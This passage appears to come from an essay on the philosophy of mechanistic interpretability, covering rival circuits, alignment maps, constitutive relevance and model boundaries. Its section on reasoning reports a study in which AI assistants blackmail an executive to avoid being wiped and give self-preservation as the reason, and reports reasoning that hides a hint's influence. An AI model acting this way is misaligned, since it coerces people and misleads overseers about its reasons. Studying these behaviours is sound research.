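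Chen and colleagues also prove that rival circuits should be common, under assumptions they consider mild. If the model is roughly linear near the prompts, the score for the right name is a sum of contributions from individual connections. As connections are added, the number of subsets grows much faster than the number of distinguishable sums. For example, 20 connections have over a million subsets. If their sums all lie between 0 and 10 and differences below 0.01 do not matter, there are only about a thousand distinct results, so many subsets must give nearly the same one. If the full model prefers the right name by a clear margin, any subset whose sum is close enough to the full model's will give the same answer. They prove that such circuits exist with little overlap, but not that each is a separate mechanism in any stronger sense, because two sums can be close by coincidence.

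### All 4,096 subsets of a neuron group

In a demonstration by the company Goodfire, the model Qwen3-32B correctly answers "Scar" to a riddle about the killing in *The Lion King*, but answers "Simba" after researchers remove a group of 18 neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asks how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary. He chose groups of 12 neurons in smaller models so that he could test every subset.

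His questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", take two steps to answer. He copied the 12 neurons' activations from a run that asked only the first step, who the main character is, and measured the effect on the logit of "Scar" minus that of "Simba". Across three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this reversed the model's preference on 28 of 32 questions, while copying the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

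Most of the group was usually unnecessary for reversing the preference. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that reversed it had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model, and for some questions a single neuron was enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each reverse the preference.

This does not mean that the models contain two mechanisms for each of those questions, because the neurons' effects roughly add up, and different combinations of neurons can easily overturn a small initial preference for the right answer. Yavuz found separate subsets in 13 of 15 cases where the initial difference was below 4 logits and in 4 of 13 where it was larger. He chose that cut-off after looking at some of the data and treats the pattern as exploratory. He also did not check what the models would write with the separate subsets in place.

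All of this holds only within the 12 neurons he selected, and he does not claim to have found the models' circuits. Part of the effect isn't specific to the question, because activations from an unrelated two-step question also considerably reduced the preference for the right answer.

### Looking for an algorithm with an alignment map

In the XOR experiments, each variable had to correspond to particular neurons. Larger networks may spread a variable over many neurons, so the interchange test needs a more general form. Atticus Geiger and colleagues took one from causal abstraction, a theory developed in earlier work on causal models, and applied it to neural networks. Roughly, an algorithm is an abstraction of a network if every intervention on the algorithm's variables has a matching intervention on the network that produces the same effect.

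An alignment map $\phi$ finds the counterpart. It is an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activation $h$ in new coordinates, some of which are assigned to the variable. The researcher copies those coordinates from the source to the base and then converts the result back into an activation:

$$z = \phi(h), \qquad z'_V = z^{\text{source}}_V, \quad z'_{\text{rest}} = z^{\text{base}}_{\text{rest}}, \qquad h' = \phi^{-1}(z').$$

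Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search trains $\phi$ so that the network's output after such swaps matches the algorithm's. In the original version, $\phi$ can only rotate the coordinates, which assumes that the network stores each variable along straight directions.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions does not by itself determine where the network represents each variable, so the researcher must also state which part of the network corresponds to which variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a given network and algorithm can be aligned in several valid ways.

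The choice of maps creates a more serious problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for the same task. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always give different activations.
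- Every layer has activations that would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof builds the map layer by layer. Because each activation belongs to only one input, a flexible enough map can in effect identify the input, compute the value the algorithm's variable should have, and store it in one coordinate. After the swap, the inverse map can select an activation that produces the output the algorithm specifies. The map then carries out the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to preserve the input and be able to produce the answer. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. They defend the second and third assumptions as good approximations for language models, but accept that these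 can fail in some settings.

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that training can find it, so they tried to train one. In their first experiment, a small network received four vectors and had to decide whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. With a flexible non-linear map, the match between the network and an algorithm that computes the two equalities separately was almost perfect in every layer. With rotations, the match got much worse in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. That result alone might suggest that the network no longer stores the equalities separately there. The most flexible maps even reached over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

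They then turned to the "Mary" task in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm chooses the answer using one variable, which records whether the second mention of the names repeats their original order. A flexible map matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. The two smallest models never learn the task, yet a flexible map still did fairly well on them after training, though worse than before it. In the largest model, a flexible map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's.

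The flexible maps sometimes failed. When the proposed algorithm for the equality task stored the first vector and did everything else in one step, accuracy stayed around 50% for all types of map. Further tests suggested that the network contained the information but the map was too small to extract it.

Choosing the class of maps is therefore a boundary decision, much like choosing between heads and features. It determines what can count as a part of the network, and the same network can pass or fail the same test depending on that choice.

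### Choosing among rivals

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. A rotation can't memorise a table of inputs and answers, and the linear results in the Pythia experiment look much more sensible than the non-linear ones. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear maps, but that they can't give a formal reason for it.

The restriction excludes any variable that a network actually stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites examples of such storage in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. It reports that no confirmed case was known in a pretrained large language model at the time, so the restriction may exclude little in practice. But some researchers consider even arbitrary linear maps too permissive.

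There is reason to agree with them. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an extra neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. No other part of the model uses the neuron's value. A separate direction determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose the neuron's value is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman. The value along the direction is −1 for a singular subject, and the verb is plural whenever that value is above 0. Rotating the two axes by 45 degrees gives new coordinates that are, up to a constant factor, the sum and difference of the old ones.

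"The man next to the counter" has a sum of −4 and a difference of −2, and "The woman next to the counter" has a sum of 2. Copying the woman's sum into the man's sentence gives a sum of 2 and a difference of −2. These correspond to 0 on the gender neuron and 2 on the number direction, so the model continues with "are". The swap makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb, although the model never uses the gender neuron. Sutter and colleagues report that distributed alignment search finds such false variables in real models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

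Preferring the smallest circuit has a similar weakness. Méloux and colleagues ask whether one extra node is enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one circuit. In GPT-2, this criterion would favour the three-connection circuit, which probably has little to do with how the model usually picks the name.

Researchers could also require an explanation to hold on new inputs. This works well against maps that memorise. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. But it is hard to decide how widely an explanation should apply. A real mechanism may apply only to some inputs, so researchers who require wide generalisation can wrongly reject it. Choosing the new inputs also redefines the target behaviour.

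Generalisation isn't sufficient either. In a separate experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, and by nearly as much on new questions. But their activations were almost the same on every question, and replacing those activations with values from another question changed nothing. The effect carried over to new questions because the neurons held no information specific to any question. Transfer between circuits is also ambiguous. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with little overlap often work on each other's inputs, which may mean they are versions of one mechanism.

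Another option is to test several variables at once. In the XOR example, both $n_1$ and $n_2$ passed as the location of "at least one" when the researcher changed one variable at a time. Suppose the researcher instead copies both variables from (0, 0) into a run on (0, 1), taking $n_1$ and $n_3$ as their locations. The algorithm's answer is 0, because "at least one" is now false. But $n_2$ is still 1, so the network's sum is $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ and it outputs 1. The same happens with $n_2$ in place of $n_1$. Treating the two neurons together as "at least one" passes every joint test, so the stricter test here rules out both single-neuron explanations and supports a better one.

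The same argument applies to the second network that Méloux and colleagues enumerated. Two of its mappings place "at least one" in different first-layer neurons but use the same third neuron for "not both". If both mappings are perfect when one variable is changed at a time, neither can be perfect when the two variables are changed together. Some of the published mappings therefore qualify only because the variables were tested separately. Distributed alignment search, as Sutter and colleagues describe it, changes several variables at once, but their results show that a sufficiently flexible map can still pass such joint tests.

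Stricter tests take more computation, because the number of combinations doubles with each added variable. They may also reject every explanation. The 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small failed the search for incomplete subsets, and a useful but approximate explanation will fail any test that allows no error. Researchers then have to decide how much error to tolerate, which can allow competing explanations to pass again. Some stricter tests also change what has to be explained. Circuits that had to match all of GPT-2's probabilities were more alike than circuits that only had to choose between two names, but they also had to reproduce predictions unrelated to indirect objects.

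Méloux and colleagues suggest going beyond the interchange test and requiring an explanation to account for everything in the network, with a causal reason for whatever it leaves out. They also mention a framework from neuroscience in which an explanation must pass several kinds of test to be trusted. Neither proposal guarantees a single explanation.

The last possibility is to accept several explanations. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, and Méloux and colleagues use this example to suggest that uniqueness may be too much to ask. If an explanation predicts what a model will do and allows people to control it, it may not matter that another does so equally well. (This wouldn't by itself make explanations relative to the boundary, since these rivals share one.)

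The comparison with physics is limited because the two formulations of mechanics agree on every experiment, whereas rival circuits may agree only on the tests run so far. Either location for "at least one" is enough to predict what happens when one variable changes, but an engineer who relied on either to change both variables would get the wrong output. Similarly, someone who wants to disable a behaviour has to know whether the rest of the model can still produce it, and they can't learn that from a single sufficient circuit.

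## Telling a working part from a background condition

Most of the tests described so far involve removing a unit and checking whether the behaviour suffers. But a behaviour can also depend on background conditions that are not part of the mechanism producing it. GPT-2 small would stop predicting "Mary" if the computer lost power, but researchers don't include the power supply in their explanation of that prediction.

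Philosophers of science use the term constitutive relevance for the relation between a mechanism's behaviour and its working parts. Something can be part of an object without being a working part of the mechanism. *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain* gives the example of an accelerating car. The engine, the accelerator and the gas tank are components of the mechanism, but the mud-flaps and windscreen wipers are not.

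Something can also help cause a behaviour without being a working part of the mechanism that produces it. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) traces this point to Wesley Salmon, who in 1984 distinguished explaining an event by its earlier causes from explaining it by what goes on within it. GPT-2 small's training text helped to cause the model's preference for "Mary", but plays no part in the computation when the model runs.

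### Craver's test

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver based a test for constitutive relevance on the way neuroscientists run experiments. Philosophers call it mutual manipulability. Let $S$ be the whole, $\psi$ its behaviour, $X$ a candidate part and $\phi$ the activity of that part. To establish that $X$'s activity is constitutively relevant to $S$'s behaviour, it is sufficient to show three things:

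- **Parthood:** $X$ is part of $S$.
- **Bottom-up:** under the conditions that the request for explanation concerns, some change to $\phi$ changes $\psi$.
- **Top-down:** under the same conditions, some change to $\psi$ changes $\phi$.

Craver required both changes to be ideal interventions, a concept he took from the philosopher James Woodward. An ideal intervention is a change made to one thing to learn its effect on another, and it can affect the second thing only through the first.

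A roundworm backs away when someone taps its head. A touch-sensitive neuron meets all three conditions for being a working part of this response, because it is part of the worm, disabling it interferes with the retreat, and tapping the head makes it fire. The air around a beating heart fails two of the conditions, because it is not part of the heart and making the heart beat faster barely changes it. Oxygen inside the heart muscle is a harder case. It seems to meet all three conditions, since the heart stops without it and a faster heartbeat uses more of it.

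Craver also proposed that $X$ is irrelevant if changing $\phi$ cannot change $\psi$ and changing $\psi$ cannot change $\phi$. This rule does not settle cases where the influence runs in only one direction. Craver sometimes applied a stricter standard in his examples, though. Mental tasks increase blood flow in the brain, but preventing the increase does not stop people from performing them, so he concluded that the change in blood flow is not a component. That conclusion follows only if a component must meet the bottom-up condition.

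### Three candidates in a network

The test also applies to a language model if $\psi$ is the model's choice of "Mary" over "John". A researcher changes this behaviour from the top down by changing the prompt. The table applies the test to a Name Mover head, the normalisation step just before the logits, and $h_3$, the part of the three-part model that always supplies 3. For $h_3$, the behaviour is that model's "yes" or "no". All of them are parts of their models.

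| Candidate | Bottom-up | Top-down | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover head | Yes | Yes | Working part |
| Normalisation, as a scaling factor | Depends on the measure | Yes | Working part or no verdict |
| Normalisation, as a fixed rule | Yes | No | No verdict |
| Constant part $h_3$ | Yes, if set to zero | No | No verdict |

The Name Mover heads are the clearest case of a working part. Interfering with them weakens the model's preference for the right name, and changing the prompt so that the right name is "Susan" changes both their activity and the model's answer.

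Normalisation divides the residual stream by a number $s$, which measures how spread out the values in the vector are. Apart from a fixed offset, the final normalisation step divides the gap between the two names' scores by $s$. If the gap is 9 and $s$ is 2.5, the logit difference is 3.6. Setting $s$ to 5 halves it to 1.8. So $s$ passes the bottom-up condition if the researcher measures the logit difference. It fails if the researcher records only which name scores higher, because no positive value of $s$ can make "John" score higher. It passes the top-down condition with either measure, because $s$ varies with the prompt.

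One could instead treat the rule "divide by the spread" as the relevant activity. Removing it throughout the model would probably ruin the model's answers, since the layers learned to work with rescaled vectors. But no prompt changes the rule, so the influence runs only from the rule to the answers.

Normalisation can be a working part of a task even though every task needs it, just as a car's engine is a working part of every journey. Craver's test has no condition about other tasks, though one could add something like the specificity gap that Li and Subramani measured. A low gap shows that a unit does not distinguish one task from another, but the unit may still contribute to each of them.

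How we classify the constant part, $h_3$, depends on what someone wants explained, just as the choice of baseline did. No input changes $h_3$, so it passes at most the bottom-up condition. If the question is why the model outputs "yes" for 1 rather than for 0, one could argue that a value of zero for $h_3$ is outside the relevant conditions, because $h_3$ is 3 in both cases. On that view, influence runs in neither direction, and $h_3$ counts as irrelevant.

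### Objections to the test

One of Bert Leuridan's (2012) two main objections to the test concerns what counts as a part. If a part is anything located inside the whole, an organism that lives inside another can qualify as a part of its host. The test may then count that organism's activity as a component of the host's behaviour.

Location does not help much in a neural network either. In Sutter and colleagues' invented model, the sum of the unused gender neuron and the number direction seems to meet all three conditions, because changing the sum changes the verb, and changing the subject from singular to plural changes the sum. Researchers can test only the units they propose, and the test does not prevent them from proposing a mixture.

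Leuridan also objects that the test turns constitutive relevance into causation. On Woodward's theory, if an ideal intervention on one thing changes another, the first is a cause of the second. Mutual manipulability would therefore make a whole and its parts causes of each other. Leuridan accepts this conclusion, but most philosophers of mechanism do not. Craver and colleagues quote David Lewis's point that speaking a whole sentence does not cause the speaking of its first half.

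Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argue that the top-down condition is impossible to meet. Their argument has four premises:

1. The behaviour of a whole cannot change unless the behaviour of at least one of its components changes.
2. A whole and its components are not cause and effect.
3. An ideal intervention on one thing with respect to another affects the other only through the first.
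4. The top-down condition requires an ideal intervention on the whole with respect to a component.

Suppose an experimenter changes the behaviour of the whole and a component changes with it. Premise 2 rules out either change causing the other, so the experimenter's action must have caused each separately, which violates premise 3. The intervention that premise 4 requires therefore cannot exist. Since no component can pass the test, mechanisms have no components if passing is necessary, and the test never identifies a component if passing is only sufficient.

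Their example is the Mimosa, a plant whose leaves fold when touched. The touch causes the leaves to move and certain cells to release potassium, which is part of that movement. The touch is not an intervention on the whole plant that then reaches the cells. Similarly, a prompt affects the Name Mover heads before it affects the answer, and nobody can change the heads by changing the answer first.

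One response is to relax the definition of an intervention. Baumgartner and Gebharter allow an intervention on the whole to change its components directly, and they require causes to come before their effects so that this does not turn components into causes. If nobody can change the whole without directly changing some component, they treat that as evidence of constitution. In a later version, the No De-Coupling theory, researchers infer constitution because it best explains why nobody can break the link between a mechanism and its components, as Şerban and Holm describe in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, instead divides the behaviour into stages. A component can cause a later stage or be an effect of an earlier one, even though it cannot cause the whole behaviour it belongs to.

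### Matched experiments

Craver and colleagues also divide the behaviour in time. They treat $\psi$ as a process that runs from an input, $\psi_{\text{in}}$, to an output, $\psi_{\text{out}}$. A top-down experiment then intervenes on the input, such as the tap on the worm's head, so nobody has to manipulate a whole with respect to its own part. Under their revised test, four results are together sufficient to show that $X$'s activity is constitutively relevant:

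- **Inhibition:** when the experimenter provides the input but suppresses $\phi$, the output changes or fails to appear.
- **Stimulation:** when the experimenter stimulates $\phi$ directly, the output appears.
- **Activation:** when the experimenter provides the input and the output appears, $\phi$ occurs too.
- **Matching:** the activity in the inhibition and stimulation experiments is of the same kind as in the activation experiment, and its values fall in an overlapping range.

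Brushing a worm's head makes the touch neuron fire faster, and making the neuron fire fast enough can kill the neuron. But brushing never makes it fire that fast, so the matching condition keeps us from concluding that the neuron's firing links the brushing to the neuron's death.

All four conditions have counterparts in a language model. Ablating a head is an inhibition experiment, and recording its activity while the model answers is an activation experiment. For stimulation, a researcher can copy the head's activity from a prompt that calls for "Mary" into a run that calls for "John" and see whether "Mary" becomes more likely. The fourth condition, matching, is easy to overlook. When Lindsey and colleagues set features to a negative multiple of their normal strength, they used values the features do not ordinarily take. Replacing Texas features with California features from a corresponding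 prompt comes closer to meeting the condition.

The constant part $h_3$ fails the revised test. Raising it from 3 to 5 makes the model output "yes" for an input of 0, because the sum rises from 3 to 5. But $h_3$ is never 5 in normal use, so the experiment does not meet the matching condition.

Something can fail the test and still be a component. Craver and colleagues mention the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the spindle that the pedals turn. Without the bracket, pedalling would not move the bicycle. Yet pedalling does not change the bracket, and nobody can make the bicycle move by stimulating the bracket. They still regard it as part of the mechanism, a stable structure that allows the moving parts to work. The normalisation rule and $h_3$ resemble the bracket.

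Redundancy also makes inhibition experiments fail. If a surgeon removes one kidney, the other keeps the concentration of the blood steady, so the experiment finds no effect even though both kidneys normally do the work. The Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small, which have backup heads, are a similar case.

Craver and colleagues identify constitutive relevance with causal betweenness, which means that the input helps to produce the part's activity, which in turn helps to produce the output. The experiments are evidence for this relation, so other evidence, such as timing or anatomy, can support it too.

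### What the revision leaves out

In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (*Ergo*), Baumgartner and Casini (2025) object that the revised test cannot separate components from everything else, because failing it does not show that a candidate isn't a component. Craver had wanted a good explanation to include all the relevant components and only those. A test that never excludes anything cannot show whether an explanation includes too much. For circuits, the test could confirm that a Name Mover head is a component, but could not show that a researcher was wrong to add a thousand other units.

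Baumgartner and Casini also argue that passing the test doesn't guarantee causal betweenness, at least if this requires an influence to travel from the input through the part to the output. They construct a case with three possible background conditions. In one, the input can activate the part, but the part has no influence on the output. In the others, the part influences the output, but the input has no influence on the part. If an experimenter happens to run each experiment under a favourable condition, all the results are positive and the values match, even though no influence ever passes through the part.

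A circuit study that pools different sentence templates could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a head responds to the repeated name only in sentences that begin with "When", and affects the answer only in sentences that begin with "Then". Recording the head's activity on the first template and ablating the head on the second would wrongly suggest that it carries the name to the answer. Baumgartner and Casini recommend keeping the background fixed, blocking the other routes, and checking whether the input still affects the output. This is easier in a network than in a worm, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt and hold any activation at a chosen value.

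Pedalling has no effect on the bicycle bracket, so Baumgartner and Casini deny that the bracket is causally between the pedalling and the motion. To keep it as a component, Craver and colleagues would have to count standing conditions as well. But then gravity, moderate temperatures and the friction of the road would also count, since the motion depends on them too. We could count only the standing conditions that are parts of the bicycle, but that would require a well-defined whole, which the revised test no longer relies on.

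The same choice arises for a language model. If all standing conditions count, the explanation includes both $h_3$ and the electricity supply. If only conditions inside the model count, it includes $h_3$ but not the electricity supply. That result depends on where the researcher drew the model's boundary, which is harder to decide once a model uses outside tools. The original test does no better, since the bracket passes its bottom-up condition but fails its top-down one.

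Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, agrees that the revision reduces constitutive relevance to causal mediation, in which one thing affects another through a third. She does not think this harms mechanistic research, because she attributes the power of its explanations to careful methods for studying complex causes, not to a separate constitutive relation. Her view seems right for someone who wants to know whether an attention head carries information about a name, but it does not help someone decide which of the model's many standing conditions to leave out of an explanation.

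### The investigator's interest

Some of these disputes arise because people refer to "the mechanism" without saying what it is a mechanism for. Craver and colleagues write that there is no mechanism of the worm or of its nervous system, only mechanisms for things the worm does. Lee and Dewhurst note that many standard definitions also describe mechanisms as being for something, which suggests that an investigator's choice of what to explain plays an important role. They find more explicit support for this view in Craver's chapter "Functions and Mechanisms: A Perspectivalist View" (2013). On this view, the limits of a mechanism depend partly on what the investigator wants to understand. Mud-flaps, for example, are irrelevant to how a car accelerates, but they are components of the mechanism that keeps mud off the car behind.

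Researchers choose which behaviour to study and how to measure it, but the model determines what happens when they ablate a head. Someone had to take an interest in GPT-2 small's errors to find that the 26-head circuit does not reproduce most of them, but that interest did not determine the result.

The view that a part's function is whatever it contributes to a phenomenon researchers care about may be too permissive. In myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, a receptor for the chemical acetylcholine is involved in causing paralysis. Under this view, researchers who study the disease could say that causing paralysis is a function of the receptor, though most people would call it a malfunction. Interpretability researchers can perhaps accept the view more easily, since they often want to explain failures and need not decide what an attention head is supposed to do.

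The philosophers Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by breaking a behaviour down into smaller functions, assigning each function to a part of the system, and testing the assignment by experiment. They discuss CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a "phone" label on it. Highlighting the label shows what influenced the answer but not why the model relied on it. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain. By Craver's revised standard, however, a neuron's response to the label is only the result of an activation experiment. To establish that the neuron is a working part, researchers would also need to suppress and stimulate it within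 its normal range.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) use the same literature to question whether a network has one true set of parts. A biologist can treat a neuron's firing as a single activity or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more mechanistic. Which level matters most depends largely on the researcher's goal, such as controlling a model's outputs or detecting deception. Williams and colleagues therefore do not assume that something has gone wrong when a larger dictionary splits a feature into several.

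The question being asked can also determine whether a part within one level is a working part or a background condition. To explain why GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John", we can take the final normalisation step as given, because changing its scale does not change which logit is higher. But an explanation of why the model gives "Mary" such a high probability has to include the step, because it sets the size of the gap between the two logits.

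## The model alone or the whole system with its tools

Software outside the model has to turn a high probability for "Mary" into an answer by picking a token, adding it to the text and running the model again. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish the language model, which only returns a probability for each possible next token, from a language model system, which is software that contains such a model and uses it to produce something useful. The simplest system adds only a rule for picking tokens. Others also add standing instructions, a memory, tools such as a search engine, or more models.

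Any test of an ability tests a whole system, because a model can't answer without a prompt and a way of picking tokens. People usually credit the ability to the model, but the same model may fail at long multiplication when it has to answer immediately and succeed when it can use a calculator.

### One multiplication, two explanations

Suppose a user asks a system for 1,234 × 5,678. The model writes a calculator request containing the two numbers. The program around the model recognises the request, runs the calculator and adds the result to the text. The model then writes "7,006,652".

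If the boundary includes only the model, the calculator's result is an input, just like the user's question. The researcher then has to explain why the model wrote a request instead of a number, and how it copied the result into its answer. To study the request, they could find a similar prompt that the model answers directly, such as 2 × 3, and patch activations between the two runs. To study the copying, they could look for attention heads that copy digits the way the Name Movers copy names. Neither experiment would explain why the answer is 7,006,652.

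If the boundary includes the calculator, the explanation also covers the arithmetic. The arithmetic is the easiest part to explain because people designed the calculator and know how it multiplies.

Now suppose the researcher changes the calculator's result to 7,006,653 and the model repeats it. In a study of the model alone, the researcher has changed an input and found that the model copies it correctly, while in a study of the whole system, the researcher has interfered with one part and found that the answer depends on it. The model might instead flag the altered result as wrong, for instance because 4 × 8 ends in 2 and so the product must too. Even an explanation of the model alone would then have to include some arithmetic.

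Other things can move inside the boundary in the same way:

| Outer edge | Still an input | New in the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| One predicted token | All the text so far, including reasoning and tool results | The computation from that text to the logits |
| A written chain of reasoning | The prompt | The text the model has written, and the rule for picking tokens |
| Tools and memory | The user's request and the outside world | Calculators, stored notes, and the program that connects them to the model |
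| Several agents | The shared task and surroundings | The other agents and the messages between them |

### Written reasoning

Without a calculator, the model could write out the partial products 9,872, 86,380, 740,400 and 6,170,000 and then add them. An attribution graph for one digit of the answer would treat these numbers as given. An explanation of how the model got from the question to the answer has to include them in the mechanism, because the model wrote them and then used them. It also has to include the rule for picking tokens, which usually involves chance, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning.

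Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much each sentence of such reasoning matters. They chose ten hard maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solves 25–75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect attempt at each. The attempts averaged 144 sentences.

In one test, they stopped the model before and after each sentence and made it answer immediately, 100 times at each point. Sentences containing calculations changed the answers most. In another test, they let the model go on reasoning from those points, again 100 times, and compared the final answers. They left out continuations that began by restating the removed sentence, since these show little about what happens without it. The importance of sentence $S_i$ is then

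$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big],$$

where $A$ is the final answer when the sentence is present, $A'$ is the answer when a different sentence $T_i$ replaces it, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far two probability distributions differ. On this measure, plans and expressions of doubt mattered more than calculations.

The tests give different results because they differ in whether they include the rest of the model's reasoning. Forcing an answer leaves out everything the model would have written next, so a calculation it has not yet done matters a great deal. When the model can continue, it will often do the same calculation anyway, so the choice of calculation matters instead.

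One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which would give 20, but the first 6 (0110) loses its leading zero, so the answer is 19. The model was on track to answer 20 until its thirteenth sentence, where it started to convert the number to decimal first. The share of continuations that ended correctly rose sharply at that point. Forcing the model to answer immediately did not reveal this change, because it had only begun the conversion.

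Bogdan and colleagues also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and recorded how the model's predictions for later sentences changed. The results agreed in direction with those from resampling for 19 of the 20 attempts, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20. They consider this correlation substantial because blocking attention is meant to measure direct effects, while resampling measures total effects. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) repeated the attention test on two larger models and compared the results with its own map of which reasoning steps build on which. The attention scores predicted the map's links no better than picking the nearest earlier steps. The test may have a weakness, or a step may build on another in meaning without depending on it much in the computation.

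### Ideas that come back

Resampling can also test whether the reasons a model writes down affect what it does. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Models sometimes blackmail the executive, and some of their reasoning contains sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". These sentences are one possible explanation for the blackmail.

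The researchers collected 20 blackmail attempts from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. A model can write a removed idea again later, much as the backup heads in GPT-2 small take over from the Name Movers, so the researchers kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the text. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed what the models did (a divergence of roughly 0.001–0.003). Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. When the researchers removed each sentence only once, all kinds of sentence looked about equally important.

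Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation statements are mostly rationalisations rather than causes of the blackmail. They caution that they tested only the text, and that something inside the model could favour self-preservation without appearing there. Their result therefore leaves open what the model's activations represent.

The choice of replacement text matters as much as the choice of baseline in an ablation. Inserting handwritten doubts or ethical objections barely changed the rate of blackmail on average, and sentences copied from other contexts did little better. But when the researchers let the model write its own sentence at that point and selected one with the intended meaning, some insertions reduced blackmail by up to 100%. Handwritten sentences may be like activations outside a unit's normal range.

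Reasoning can also carry an influence that it never mentions. The researchers found 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, made a model at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose a particular wrong answer. For each question, they took one chain of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted longer and longer portions of it into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 answers for each portion. The hinted answer usually became gradually more common, with no single sentence responsible. An explanation of the last few tokens could leave out the hint, because the preceding text already carries its effect, but an explanation of the whole response needs the hint as an input and the slanted reasoning as part of the mechanism.

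### Reading the steps or measuring them

A chain of reasoning looks much easier to understand than a list of attention heads, but readers may not be able to tell which steps matter. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define a step's importance as the change it makes in the probability that the model reaches its original final answer:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s).$$

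Here $V(s)$ is the probability before the step and $Q(s,a)$ the probability after it. They estimated both from 50 continuations at each step. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote, in very similar words, that it might have made an error. The first time, this made no difference to the probability. The second time, the model found a wrong sign in the coordinates of a point, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

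Du and colleagues asked language models to identify the important steps from the text. Capable models beat a baseline set by how common such steps are, but fell well short of the best score that measurement noise allows. A model trained for this task came close to that limit on solutions with wrong answers but remained far from it on correct ones. The text therefore contains some evidence of which steps matter, but not enough to replace the experiment.

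Du and colleagues' further conclusion, that a model's "thinking" mode helps mainly because more problems are effectively solved before the response begins, seems less secure. In the smallest model they tested, the share of responses that were more likely than not, from the first step, to end correctly rose from 24% to 61% when the mode was on. But the continuations behind these figures include all the reasoning the model goes on to write, so a high probability at the start shows that the model can reliably work out the answer in writing. To show that it already has the answer, a researcher would have to stop it from writing out its reasoning.

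Resampling explains how the model tends to reach an answer, which is different from explaining one particular text. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, distinguish causes inside the model, causes across the many texts it could write, and causes within a text it has already written. Their method, AttriCoT, addresses the last kind. It deletes parts of a finished text and measures how much less probable the remaining steps become, without letting the model write anything new. It then fits the sum

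$$\log P(y_t) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\, I(x_s) + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, I(y_\tau),$$

where each $I$ is 1 if a part of the prompt ($x_s$) or an earlier step ($y_\tau$) is present and 0 if it is missing. The weight $\beta_{\tau,t}$ says how much step $\tau$ matters to step $t$.

In the multiplication example, deleting "1,234 × 8 = 9,872" from the finished text would probably make the later addition less likely, so AttriCoT would give the step a high weight. If the model could continue from the point of deletion, it would probably redo the calculation and reach the same answer, so resampling would give the step a low weight. The results are compatible because the first concerns this particular text and the second concerns how the model usually gets the answer.

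Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four models and five sets of problems. On school maths, its scores predicted the effects of altering the text up to 15–30% better than the attention test from *Thought Anchors*. The comparison probably favours AttriCoT somewhat, since the method also computes its scores by altering the text.

### Tools and memory

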